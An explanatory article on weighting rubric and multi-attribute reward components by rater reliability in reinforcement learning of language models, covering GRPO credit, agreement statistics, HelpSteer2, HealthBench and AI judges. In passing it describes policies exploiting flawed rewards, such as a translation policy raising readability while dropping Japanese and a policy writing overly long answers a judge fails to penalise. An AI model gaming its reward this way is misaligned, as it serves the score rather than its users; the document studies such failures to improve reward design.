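# Weighting reward components by the reliability of their human judgments

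## Rewards built from several criteria, and what their weights do

The reward used to train an AI language model often adds up an answer's scores on several criteria, such as factual accuracy and clarity. People agree closely on some criteria and much less on others, as do the AI judges that often score in their place. Reliability weighting is a proposal to give more weight in the sum to the criteria that judges score more consistently.

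Weighting criteria by how reliably people score them reduces the influence of scores that would have come out differently on a second reading, from which a model can learn little. But the criteria that are easiest to score may not be the ones that matter. For an answer to a medical question, it is easier to judge whether it follows the requested format than whether the advice is sound, though the soundness of the advice is much more important. The right weights also depend on whether they are meant to help estimate an answer's quality from noisy scores or to guide what the model improves. Weights that work well for estimating quality may work badly for guiding improvement, because training moves the model towards whatever the reward favours.

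### How a policy learns from a reward

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy. In each round of training, the policy receives a prompt and writes an answer, a procedure assigns the answer a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make highly rewarded answers more probable. In mathematics and programming, the procedure can be a simple program that compares the result with a known solution or runs a set of tests. Such checks are hard to exploit, but cameronrwolfe notes in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* that they limit the method to tasks with outcomes a machine can check. Tasks such as giving medical advice or writing essays need another way to assign rewards.

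The algorithm in most of the work discussed here is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It has the policy write several answers to the same prompt and compares them. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, set out the usual calculation:

credit for an answer = (its reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with positive credit more likely and answers with negative credit less likely. Some variants leave out the division. Either way, only differences in reward between answers to the same prompt affect the policy, so it learns nothing from a prompt when every answer in the group earns the same reward.

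### Two ways to build the reward

One way to build a reward from several criteria is to train a separate network, a reward model, with one output per attribute. In *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), raters scored answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and a model with five outputs learned to predict those ratings. A weighted sum can turn the outputs into a single reward. *Multi-Head ProbeRM* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) takes the plain average of five outputs (accuracy, compliance, clarity, coverage and fidelity), so each counts for a fifth. The paper contrasts this with the older kind of reward model, which has only one output and can give similar scores to a fluent but inaccurate answer and a correct but incomplete one, for completely different reasons.

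The other way is a rubric, a written list of criteria, usually with an importance weight for each. A judge, meaning a language model that scores answers in place of a person, checks the answer against each criterion. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, made this into a training method for medicine and science. Each prompt had its own rubric of 7 to 20 items, the policy wrote 16 answers per prompt, and the judge returned 1 or 0 for each criterion. The reward was

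reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / W

where c is the score on a criterion, w its weight, and W the total of the positive weights. The division keeps rewards comparable between prompts with long and short rubrics. With weights of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3, an answer that satisfies the first and the last criterion earns 1.3 / 2.0 = 0.65. The original formula divides by the sum of all weights, which comes to the same thing because Gunjal and colleagues phrased even the pitfalls positively ("The response avoids misinformation"). Where a rubric has negative weights, *RAR^2* (2026), from Tencent's Hunyuan team and three universities, keeps them in the sum and leaves them out of the divisor.

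Gunjal and colleagues also gave the judge the whole rubric and asked for one rating from 1 to 10. This did best overall in their experiments, and they describe fixed weighted sums as more controllable but sometimes brittle. The single rating leaves no explicit weights to adjust, so reliability weighting in the strict sense applies only to the weighted sums.

Some reward components can be checked by a program instead of a judge. *RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026), a rubric for the safety of AI agents, uses programs to check every kind of criterion except refusals. For instance, a program checks whether the agent called a required tool. Such a check gives the same result every time, so a reward can combine components that have no random error with components that have a lot.

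### Where people come in

Human judgment enters such a reward at four points, and it can be inconsistent at each of them.

People write the criteria, or supply what a language model needs to write them. Gunjal and colleagues tested models on 1,000 held-out conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. The overall score was 34.8% after training on human-written rubrics, 35.9% with machine-written rubrics based on reference answers, and 32.0% with machine-written rubrics made without those answers. Human input therefore helped, whether it came as rubrics or as reference answers.

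People also set the importance weights. For *MoReBench* (2025), a test of moral reasoning, they were told to give each criterion a nonzero whole number from −3 to +3, where +3 means the answer is fundamentally flawed without it and +1 means it is a "nice-to-have". Gunjal and colleagues assigned numbers by hand to four labels, with 1.0 for "essential", 0.7 for "important", 0.3 for "optional" and 0.9 for "pitfall". These numbers are rough, but using some kind of importance weights seems to help. In *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026), training one small policy with importance-based weights raised its win rate on a standard benchmark by 40.87% over the untrained model, compared with 14.12% for equal weights.

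The main human input to a reward model with several outputs is the labelling of answers. HelpSteer2 used about 1,000 raters, with at least three for every answer. Someone also has to check the judge. For roughly 3,000 HealthBench prompts, Gunjal and colleagues took an answer that practitioners had approved, altered a copy of it, and counted how often the judge scored the approved answer higher.

Reliability weighting concerns the scores, whether from raters or a judge. The importance weights are also human judgments, and people may disagree about them just as much, but that is a separate problem.

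### Importance weight and effective weight

The importance weight is the weight someone gives a criterion in a rubric, based on how much it is supposed to matter. The effective weight is how much the criterion actually influences the total. The two can differ greatly because a criterion affects a comparison only to the extent that the answers differ on it.

Suppose a policy writes four answers to a question about a rash, and a judge scores them on three criteria (the numbers are invented):

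| Answer | Names the likely cause (weight 1.0) | Says when to see a doctor (0.7) | Uses plain language (0.3) | Reward | Reward minus group mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | +0.25 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.85 | +0.10 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.65 | −0.10 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | −0.25 |

All four answers name the likely cause, so the criterion with the largest weight adds 0.50 to every reward, and subtracting the mean removes it. The last column would be the same if all four had failed this criterion. Raising its weight from 1.0 to 5.0 does not change the credits either. The divisor W grows from 2 to 6, which shrinks all the differences to a third of their size, but GRPO cancels this when it divides by the standard deviation.

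Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, sampled groups of answers to 1,300 prompts and had a judge score every criterion. Between 45 and 51% of the weight within rubric categories was on criteria that every answer passed or every answer failed. Human importance weights were essentially uncorrelated with how much the answers differed on each criterion.

When the answers' scores do differ, the size of the spread matters. In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) proved that the correlation between a reward component and the final credit grows with the component's standard deviation. Their toy example adds two components with standard deviations of 1 and 5. If the two are uncorrelated, the formula gives correlations of about 0.20 and 0.98, so the narrower component has little effect on the credit even though its weight is no lower. In a more realistic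 test, they trained models to translate English into readable Japanese, scoring accuracy and readability separately. The readability scores varied more. One policy's readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60, and a sample translation from it contained no Japanese characters.

Spread can come from real differences between answers or from random error, which would average out over repeated judgments. The arithmetic treats both alike, so a noisy criterion will tend to have more effective weight than its importance weight suggests. This is probably the best reason to consider reliability at all. In one simulation by Ichihara and colleagues, three components shared the same underlying value and differed mainly in their noise, with standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1. GRPO learned slowly, or not at all, from the two less noisy components. The researchers'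 remedy, dividing each component by its own spread, evens out the components' influence, but a component that is mostly noise then counts as much as a clean one.

Besides spread, how clearly a judge's scores separate answers that satisfy a criterion from those that don't can make the criterion's actual influence differ from its stated influence. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish weighting, which rescales each criterion's contribution before the sum, from aggregation, which covers how each raw score is converted and combined. They work with judges that return a degree of confidence instead of a yes or no. They define a criterion's gain as the average score of answers that satisfy it minus the average score of answers that do not. Each criterion then counts in proportion to its weight times its gain. If two criteria have equal weights,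 one that the judge scores decisively (gain 0.9) has three times the influence of one it scores less decisively (gain 0.3).

Evening out the gains mostly did not improve the reward. With raw confidence scores from one judge model, the share of answer groups in the fully correct order fell from 75.30 to 70.26% on one dataset and from 14.87 to 12.39% on another, even though the correction used the true labels. This is partly because dividing by a small gain also enlarges the noise in that criterion's scores. The correction also seems to do some harm by removing a crude reliability weighting that confidence scores already contain, since uncertain judgments produce small gains. The correct order depended only on how many criteria each answer satisfied, so the result is not evidence about criteria of unequal importance.

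### The proposal in four forms

*A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) would class all this as "reward composition", which it describes as determining how objectives with different scales and reliability influence training. Explaining what reliability weighting adds requires two definitions. An answer's true score on a criterion is the average score it would get over endlessly many comparable judgments. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from true differences between answers rather than random error. It runs from 0 (all noise) to 1 (no noise) and differs from agreement, which is the extent to which different raters give the same answer the same score. Here, w is the importance weight and r is the reliability.

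The simplest form multiplies a criterion's weight w by its reliability r, so a perfectly reliable criterion keeps its full weight and one with zero reliability is dropped. *Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar method. It combines ten safety rules and gives a rule less weight the higher the entropy of its ratings, meaning the more evenly they spread over the scale. On one dataset, entropy correlated at −0.96 with a rule's accuracy in picking the answer people preferred. Entropy is a doubtful stand-in for reliability, though, because ratings also spread out when answers really do differ. The method also has no importance weights, so a rule's weight depends only on the entropy of its ratings.

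A harsher form divides the importance weight by the variance of the random error. A criterion that a program checks without error would then get an infinite weight. This form makes most sense when all criteria are evidence about the same thing. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) makes that assumption. It treats pass-or-fail criteria like exam questions that measure a single ability, and shows that the best weight is the criterion's sensitivity to quality divided by the variance of its verdicts. The importance points no longer affect the reward. If a rubric combines qualities that people value separately, such as safety and style, the assumption fails and the derivation no longer holds.

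The third form is a reliability gate, which removes any criterion whose scores are too unreliable and leaves the other weights unchanged. *RAR^2* uses such a gate and estimates reliability during training from repeated judgments of each answer. The divisor then covers only the remaining criteria, so they take over the removed criterion's share.

The last form changes the scores instead of the weights. It shrinks each score towards the mean, so a score x on a criterion with mean m and reliability r becomes m + r(x − m). A very high or very low score on a noisy criterion therefore moves most of the way back to the mean. Within a group of answers, this often has the same effect as multiplying the weight w by r. If all the answers share one mean and one reliability, both methods multiply every difference between the answers by r. The results differ when some answers have more judgments than others,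 or when the scores shrink towards different means.

Weighting raters and discarding disputed examples are older practices that differ from all four. In preparing HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues and their vendor removed the work of raters who consistently disagreed with others, and where an answer had up to five ratings, they kept the three that agreed best. They then discarded the roughly 10% of samples whose helpfulness ratings still differed by more than two points. This filtering changes which judgments go into the data but not how much coherence counts relative to correctness, and raters still agreed much less about coherence than about correctness afterward.

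### A running example

An invented case with two criteria will serve to compare the forms. The first criterion is "follows the format", with an importance of 0.3 and a reliability of 0.9. The second is "advice is sound", with an importance of 0.7 and a reliability of 0.4. On both, the true scores have a variance of 1. Because reliability is the true variance divided by the total variance, the rest follows:

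| Criterion | Importance weight | Reliability | True variance | Error variance | Variance of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the format | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.11 | 1.11 |
| Advice is sound | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1 | 1.50 | 2.50 |

Reliability gaps as large as the one in the example occur in real data. *Poolwise* (2026) reports a single-rater reliability of 0.63 for correctness and 0.26 for coherence in HelpSteer2. Correctness, the more central quality, is also the more reliably judged there. The example reverses this because the proposal is most contentious when the more central quality is the less reliable one.

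The developer wants the target composite, which is 0.3 times the true format score plus 0.7 times the true advice score, but has only the composite of the observed scores. In the target, advice has 2.3 times the influence of format. In the observed composite, with no adjustment for reliability, it has 3.5 times the influence (0.7 × √2.50 against 0.3 × √1.11), and all of the excess comes from noise.

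## How far raters agree, and on which criteria

The running example assumes a reliability of 0.9 for format and 0.4 for sound advice. To get such numbers, a developer has several people score the same answers and summarises how well their scores match. The same criterion can look excellent by one measure of agreement and worthless by another.

### Measures of agreement

Raw agreement is the share of answers to which two raters give the same score. It flatters them, because two people who gave out verdicts at random would also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

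kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the raters would match if each kept their usual rate of "met" verdicts but assigned them at random. If one rater marks 60% of the answers "met" and the other 50%, by chance they would both mark 30% "met" (0.6 × 0.5) and both mark 20% "not met" (0.4 × 0.5), so chance agreement is 0.50. Kappa is 1 when the raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance.

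Plain kappa treats a 3 against a 4 as a full disagreement, just like a 0 against a 4. For ordered scales, researchers often prefer quadratic-weighted kappa, which takes the size of the gap into account:

weighted kappa = 1 − (mean squared difference between the raters' scores for the same answer) / (mean squared difference between scores paired at random)

A gap of four points then counts sixteen times as much as a gap of one.

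The intraclass correlation starts from variances instead:

intraclass correlation = true variance between answers / (true variance between answers + variance between ratings of the same answer)

In this form it estimates the reliability of a single rater's scores, so it is the natural choice for r in a reliability weight. Other forms estimate the reliability of several raters' average score, which is usually higher, or ignore consistent differences in strictness between raters. Both can give much higher numbers for the same scores.

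The fourth measure, AC1, comes from the statistician Kilem Gwet. It has the same formula as kappa but defines chance agreement differently. For a yes-or-no criterion, chance agreement is 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of both raters' verdicts that are "met". This is 0.50 when half the verdicts are "met" and close to zero when nearly all of them are.

### Rules that answers rarely break

The measures differ most when nearly every answer meets a criterion. In this invented case, two raters score 100 answers on two criteria:

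| | Names the likely cause | Gives no dangerous advice |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters say "met" | 48 | 95 |
| Both say "not met" | 47 | 0 |
| Only the first says "met" | 3 | 3 |
| Only the second says "met" | 2 | 2 |
| Raw agreement | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Chance agreement in kappa | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.90 | −0.02 |
| Intraclass correlation | 0.90 | −0.02 |
| Chance agreement in AC1 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
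| AC1 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The raters disagree on five answers in each column. On the safety rule, they pass 98% and 97% of the answers, so chance alone would produce 95% agreement, and kappa falls to about zero. The intraclass correlation also falls to about zero because the answers hardly differ. Multiplying the rule's weight by its reliability would remove it from the reward.

The set contains hardly any dangerous advice, so these results don't show that the raters cannot recognise it. If two of the 95 answers had been breaches that both raters caught, raw agreement would still be 95%, but kappa would be 0.42. Because two answers can change kappa this much, it is a poor basis for a weight.

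The high AC1 does not show that the raters can recognise a breach either. Two raters who each passed a random 97.5% of the answers without reading them would also agree about 95% of the time and get an AC1 of about 0.95. To find out whether raters recognise breaches, a developer has to show them answers that contain breaches.

In *EvidenceAgentBench*, a test of AI agents that search the medical literature, Gumus (2026) reports both kappa and AC1 because most answers meet most criteria. When two AI judges scored 169 answers, kappa over all criteria together was 0.79 and AC1 was 0.80, so the choice of coefficient made almost no difference for the rubric as a whole. The choice becomes a problem when agreement is calculated for each criterion separately, as reliability weighting requires.

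Sometimes a low kappa does reflect real disagreement. One criterion in the same test penalises an answer for citing an irrelevant source. One judge applied the penalty to 1% of the answers and the other to 43%, so they agreed on at most 58% of the answers, and kappa was at most about 0.03. They apparently read the criterion differently, and Gumus leaves open whether it covers sources that are relevant but indirect. Without this penalty, agreement on the remaining criteria was 93%, up from 90%. Raw agreement is therefore worth reporting with kappa. If raw agreement is high and kappa is low, it may only be that answers rarely fail the criterion, but if both are low, the raters disagree.

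### Why the answers and the raters matter

The safety rule is an extreme case, but the reliability of every criterion depends on how much the answers truly differ. In the running example, the advice scores have a true variance of 1 and an error variance of 1.5, so their reliability is 0.40. If training improves the weakest advice until the true variance is 0.25, and the raters make the same errors as before, the reliability falls to 0.14. A reliability coefficient therefore describes a criterion only for a particular set of answers and raters.

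The ratings in HelpSteer2 are a good test of how much this matters. Wang and colleagues calculated quadratic-weighted kappa for its five attributes at three stages of the work. *Poolwise* also estimates the reliability of a single rater by comparing each rater with the others who scored the same answer.

| Attribute | Kappa, first collection | Kappa, after improvements | Kappa, final data | Reliability of one rater | Mean score (0 to 4) | Standard deviation |
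|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.791 | 0.62 | 2.87 | 1.27 |
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.715 | 0.793 | 0.63 | 2.96 | 1.27 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.387 | 0.428 | 0.26 | 3.64 | 0.65 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.416 | 0.427 | 0.31 | 1.70 | 0.70 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.536 | 0.548 | 0.44 | 2.00 | 0.76 |

Between the first two stages, the researchers and their vendor clarified the guidelines for unclear cases, such as whether coherence should take earlier turns of the conversation into account. At least two people reviewed every rating. The team also selected raters and ratings as described earlier, removing answers with widely differing helpfulness ratings last. Overall, the team discarded about half of the ratings collected.

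Much of the improvement seems to come from this selection. For helpfulness, *Poolwise* reports a single-rater reliability of 0.48 with all raters included and 0.78 with only the three ratings kept for each answer. These figures are close to the starting and final kappas, so raters may not have become much better at judging helpfulness, even though kappa rose a lot.

The selection also raised agreement more for some attributes than for others. The last step, which was based only on helpfulness, raised kappa by 0.085 for helpfulness and by 0.078 for correctness, whose correlation with helpfulness is 0.94. Kappa for complexity and verbosity rose by only about 0.01 each. If a developer had started with equal importance weights and multiplied them by kappa, correctness would have received 2.8 times the weight of coherence after the first collection and 1.9 times in the final data.

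### Is coherence hard to judge?

Coherence had the lowest agreement in the first two stages and was level with complexity at the end. Raters may find coherence hard to judge, or nearly all the answers may have been coherent, with little difference between them. The mean of 3.64 out of 4 and the small standard deviation suggest the second explanation.

The published figures allow a rough check. Suppose the final kappa is the reliability of one rater, and each published score is the average of three ratings with independent errors. The variance of the published scores is then the true variance plus a third of the error variance of a single rating, which gives these estimates:

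| Attribute | True variance between answers | Error variance of one rating |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 1.48 | 0.39 |
| Correctness | 1.48 | 0.39 |
| Coherence | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Complexity | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| Verbosity | 0.45 | 0.37 |

By this estimate, raters' errors were about as large on coherence as on correctness. Coherence has a lower kappa because the answers differed only a fifth as much on it. If the answers had differed as much on coherence as on correctness, the same raters' kappa on coherence would have been about 0.79. With the lower reliabilities from *Poolwise*, the estimated errors are smaller on coherence than on correctness.

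The estimate may somewhat understate how hard coherence is to rate. When most answers belong at the top of the scale, raters can only err downwards, which limits the size of their errors. Some of the early disagreement was probably about what "coherence" meant, since the guidelines needed clarifying. Still, the large gap in agreement between correctness and coherence is due more to the answers than to the raters.

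In training, a low weight for coherence can be reasonable as long as the policy's answers are all about equally coherent, because most differences in their coherence scores are then noise. If the policy begins to write incoherent answers, there would be real differences in coherence, and a weight based on the old data would be far too low.

GRPO only compares answers to the same prompt, and subtracting the group mean removes rating differences between prompts. In the HelpSteer2 training data, *Poolwise* attributes 64% of the variance in complexity ratings to such differences, compared with at most 8% for the other four attributes. This is plausible, since some questions need more complex answers than others. The single-rater reliability of 0.31 for complexity therefore probably overstates how well a rater can tell which of two answers to the same prompt is more complex.

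### Student essays: disagreement on the parts, agreement on the sum

*Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues, 2026) studied 631 written answers by German students to four tasks in economics and four in medicine. Two to five trained raters had scored each answer. The researchers mainly measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but can handle more than two raters and missing scores. It has the same problem as kappa with criteria that nearly every answer meets.

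One criterion, used in all eight tasks, was whether the student had made a serious attempt. The raters were unanimous on 93% of the answers in a task about pilots' pay and 96% in a task about a wind park, but alpha was 0.15 for the first task and 0.84 for the second. Raters marked so few answers as failed attempts that alpha depends almost entirely on whether they marked the same ones.

Agreement on other criteria varied between tasks for different reasons. Alpha for whether the answer reached a clear conclusion was between 0.32 and 0.54 in three economics tasks but 0.035 in the fourth, apparently because of one rater. The raters were unanimous on 29% of the answers there, so the low alpha reflects real disagreement. The intraclass correlation for the same scores was 0.59, but this version measures the reliability of the raters' average score and ignores constant differences in strictness,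 so it would be misleading as the reliability of one rater.

A common rule of thumb requires an alpha of at least 0.67 for even tentative conclusions. Only 32 of the 95 individual criteria reached it, 3 of 27 in economics and 29 of 68 in medicine. Most of the medical criteria were about whether the answer mentioned a specific thing, which may explain the difference, although Baumartz and colleagues found no consistent pattern between types of criteria. In a task about a toddler's ear infection, alpha was above 0.7 for seven of the eight criteria about particular complications, but it was 0.12 for whether the student had identified the most likely diagnosis. Weighting these criteria by reliability would have made the complications count for much more than the diagnosis.

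The raters agreed better on the total, which was the average of all criteria except the one about a serious attempt. Its alpha ranged from 0.57 to 0.75 across the eight tasks. In each economics task, no criterion except the serious attempt had a higher alpha than the total. Baumartz and colleagues conclude that raters agree more on a holistic assessment than on the details. But the raters never gave a holistic score, since the total was calculated from their verdicts on the criteria.

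A simpler explanation is that errors on different criteria partly cancel out, while true scores on related criteria add up. If five criteria have equal weights and variances, independent errors and a reliability of 0.4 each, their sum has a reliability of 0.4 when the true scores are uncorrelated and 0.67 when they correlate at 0.5.

The policy learns from the total reward, which can be fairly reliable even when its individual criteria are not, provided they measure related qualities. Low agreement on each of these criteria is therefore not enough reason to drop them. Combining scores would help much less in a rubric that covers unrelated qualities, such as safety and style.

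### Agreement with AI judges

When a judge replaces human raters, researchers usually compare its scores with reference labels. This measures how well the judge matches those labels, not how well people agree with each other. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, a software framework for scoring with rubrics, made this comparison for 100 synthetic chatbot conversations and six criteria.

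The judge gave the same verdict as the reference labels on factual accuracy in 87% of cases, with a plain kappa of 0.642. Naturalness, which has an ordered scale, had a higher quadratic-weighted kappa of 0.719. On the four criteria with ordered scales, the judge gave the exact reference score at most 58% of the time but was within one step in 85 to 93% of cases, and weighted kappa penalizes one-step differences only lightly. Factual accuracy therefore ranks first by raw agreement, while naturalness ranks first by kappa. Rao and Callison-Burch advise against ranking types of criteria by these numbers. A developer who used kappa as the measure of reliability would give naturalness extra weight partly because of its scale.

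A judge with high overall accuracy can also miss most errors of one kind. The judge classified response length correctly in 81% of cases. It caught 70% of the responses that were too brief, but only 14% of those that were too wordy. A policy trained on this judge could therefore often write too much without losing any reward.

In another test, two AI judges scored reports by research agents on 931 criteria. They disagreed on 27.9% of verdicts about critical analysis, but on 14 to 15% of those about depth or listing items. This fits the common view that checking whether something is present is easier than assessing an argument.

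### What 186 physicians disagreed about

The most detailed evidence on human disagreement comes from HealthBench. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 yes-or-no judgments by 186 physicians on 34 criteria. The judgments covered 29,511 cases, each a combination of a conversation, a response and a criterion, and 94.1% of the cases had judgments from exactly two physicians. The physicians judged the criterion met 77.0% of the time and disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

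Differences between criteria account for 15.8% of the variance in the verdicts, which means that responses meet some criteria more often than others. Differences between physicians account for only 2.4%, so the physicians were about equally strict. Neither explains the remaining 81.8%.

Borgohain and Mariathas's statistical model has no separate term for the case, so this remainder includes real differences between responses that both physicians recognised, as well as noise in the physicians' judgments of particular cases. Their interpretation of the remainder as noise therefore seems too strong. The published figures allow a rough estimate of each part. Pairs of physicians disagreed about 22% of the time, which corresponds to a variance of 0.11 between verdicts on the same case, out of a total of 0.18. By this estimate, about 59 of the 81.8 percentage points are disagreement over particular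 cases, which is still the largest part, and about 23 are differences on which the physicians agreed. The estimate also implies that, within a typical criterion, one physician's verdict has a reliability of only about 0.3.

The criterion accounts for just 3.6 to 6.9% of the variance in disagreement between physicians, depending on the statistical model and the measure of disagreement. Knowing which criterion the physicians were judging therefore helps somewhat to predict whether a response will pass, but very little to predict whether two physicians will agree on it.

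Physician disagreement varies only moderately across HealthBench's seven groups of material. Physicians disagreed most on context seeking (whether a response asks for information it needs, 30.0%) and emergency referrals (25.8%). They disagreed least on hedging (how a response deals with uncertainty, 19.2%).

Value-laden wording, such as asking whether something is "appropriate", went with somewhat more disagreement than factual wording. Borgohain and Mariathas had three language models classify the criteria as factual, procedural or normative. The problem with kappa arose here too. The models agreed 80% of the time, but because they called most criteria normative, chance agreement was 65% and kappa only 0.43. An increase of one standard deviation in normative wording would raise a disagreement rate of 22.5% to about 26%. The statistical model that included wording, along with the length of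 the criterion and of the response, explained only about 1.2% of the disagreement.

Most other explanations for the physicians' disagreement also failed. No two medical specialties differed reliably in their disagreement rates. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians changed the overall rate by 0.06 percentage points. Simple features such as response length predicted which cases physicians would disagree on slightly better than chance, and numerical representations of the full text did no better than chance.

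Missing context in the conversation and the quality of the response each explained about 3% of the disagreement. Physicians mostly agreed on clearly good responses and disagreed more on borderline ones. Part of the effect of quality is arithmetic, since disagreement can be greatest when the pass rate is near 50%.

No physician judged the same case twice, so the data cannot show how much of the disagreement comes from momentary inconsistency and how much from lasting differences of opinion.

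### How much a single weight can do

Reliability weighting usually gives each criterion one weight for all answers. On HealthBench, this could address only a small part of the disagreement. In one version of the analysis, the criterion explains 3.9% of the variance in whether physicians disagree. The disagreement rates of the 34 criteria would then have a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points, with many rates between about 14% and 31%.

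A developer might lower the weight of a criterion on which physicians disagreed in 31% of cases. This reduces its influence in those cases, but equally in the 69% where they agreed. A criterion with a 14% disagreement rate would keep nearly all its weight, even in the cases where physicians disagreed.

Differences between criteria can still matter even though the percentages are small. A rate of 31% is more than twice 14%, and over thousands of training examples that could noticeably change how much noise each criterion adds. Rubrics that combine simple format checks with difficult medical judgments probably have larger gaps than the HealthBench criteria, which all concern how to respond to a health question, so a single weight per criterion could help more with those rubrics.

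To deal with disagreement over particular cases, a developer would need to estimate reliability for each answer on each criterion. Attempts to predict disagreement from the text failed, which suggests that this requires several judgments of the same answer. The inexpensive way to get them is to run an AI judge repeatedly, as *RAR^2* does. But repeated runs only show how consistent the judge is with itself, and a judge can return the same verdict every time on a case where physicians disagree.

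## When consistent judgments are wrong and disagreement is informative

Raters can agree when judging a criterion because they all make the same mistake, or disagree because each has noticed something real. Reliability weighting assumes that criteria with more agreement are better measures, and this can therefore be wrong.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is about how closely a second judgment would match the first. Validity is about how well a score reflects the quality that the criterion names. The true score helps to keep them apart. It contains no random error, so any gap between the true score and the quality is a failure of validity, which more judgments of the same kind cannot repair. All four combinations are possible, as in these invented cases:

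| Who judges what | Reliability of one score | Correlation of the true score with the quality |
|---|---|---|
| Raters check whether an answer follows the format | 0.9 | 1.00 |
| Raters asked about sound advice reward the longer answer | 0.9 | 0.30 |
| Careful physicians judge whether the advice is sound | 0.4 | 0.95 |
| Hurried raters pass advice that strikes them as confident | 0.4 | 0.30 |

The physicians know what to look for but often misjudge a particular answer, and their errors cancel out over many judgments. The raters who mistake length for quality rarely disagree, because anyone can see which answer is longer. Their scores are somewhat related to soundness, since longer answers often cover more, but adding more of these raters only measures length more precisely. With equal importance weights, multiplying by reliability would give the length-based scores 2.25 times the weight of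 the physicians' scores.

### Judges that agree with themselves

An AI judge normally picks each word of its output partly at random, so it can return different verdicts on the same answer. A setting called temperature controls the randomness. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites earlier tests in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. A developer can therefore raise a judge's measured reliability by setting the temperature to 0.

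*RAR²*, which introduced the method that drops unreliable criteria, reports that making a judge more consistent can make its verdicts worse. Two human experts labelled each combination of answer and criterion, and a third settled disagreements. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next word, made the judge more stable, but its agreement with the experts was more than 15% lower than with high reasoning effort. This held on both HealthBench and PRBench, a set of finance and law tasks. Agreement also rose with reasoning effort, so part of the gap may come from how much the judge reasoned rather than from greedy decoding.

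Removing randomness from a judge's verdicts can lose information. Suppose a judge would pass a flawed answer 60% of the time and a good answer 90% of the time. Averaging its verdicts over several random runs will usually give the good answer a higher score, but if the judge always returns its more probable verdict, it passes both answers every time.

Differences in stability between judges are also a poor guide to differences in accuracy. When the same team had judges score 100 PRBench answers four times, GPT-6 Astra gave 76% of the answers the same total every time, and Claude Opus 5 did so for 62%. In a separate test on PRBench, both models matched the experts' verdicts 82 to 83% of the time.

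In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) found the same pattern in essay scoring. Twelve LLM judges scored 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam. Each judge needed at most two runs per essay to reproduce its own scores with a coefficient of at least 0.80. Yet the judges' correlations with the human scores were only 0.47 to 0.56, and averaging more runs did not improve accuracy. Error in the human scores probably explains some of the gap, since each essay had only one set.

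The judges also differed in strictness by up to 219 points on a scale of 1,000. A constant difference does no harm in GRPO as long as the same judge scores every answer in a group. The modest correlations are more worrying because they imply that judges and people often rank the essays differently.

A judge can also be consistent because it overlooks things. For example, a judge that gave every answer the same score would be perfectly consistent. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, examined how seven judges respond to changes in a text's surface, such as its length or format, and to changes in its meaning. With every judge tuned to be at least 0.90 stable under surface changes, stability was 0.945 but responsiveness to changes in meaning was only 0.319. The judges noticed when a claim was broadened but largely missed it when a claim was asserted more strongly.

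### Judges that agree with each other

AI judges that learned from similar data may share blind spots, yet developers often combine several judges and treat their agreement as evidence that the scores are right. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) tested for shared blind spots with 42 judges and two collections of questions and answers in Indian languages.

One collection has 1,182 answers in eight languages about health, finance and everyday life. Three people and five of the judges scored every answer on three criteria. Task quality is the objective one, because it concerns requirements that a rater can verify. The researchers class the other two as subjective: whether the language would seem natural to a native speaker, and whether the answer contains unsupported content ("hallucinations"). These are the average correlations between pairs:

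| Criterion | Two judges | Two people | One judge and one person | Judge–person as a share of person–person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 | 88% |
| Natural language | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 | 58% |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 | 66% |

On the subjective criteria, judges agree with each other about as well as people do, but they agree much less with people. For natural language, a reliability weight would be 0.36 whether it was based on agreement between judges or agreement between people, so the judge-based weight would not show that the judges are partly measuring something else.

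The comparison has to be between individuals, because an average of several people is less noisy than one person and therefore easier to match. On task quality, a judge's correlation with one person is 0.418, lower than the 0.474 between two people. Using the judge's correlation with the average of all three people, 0.519, would make the judge look better than a person.

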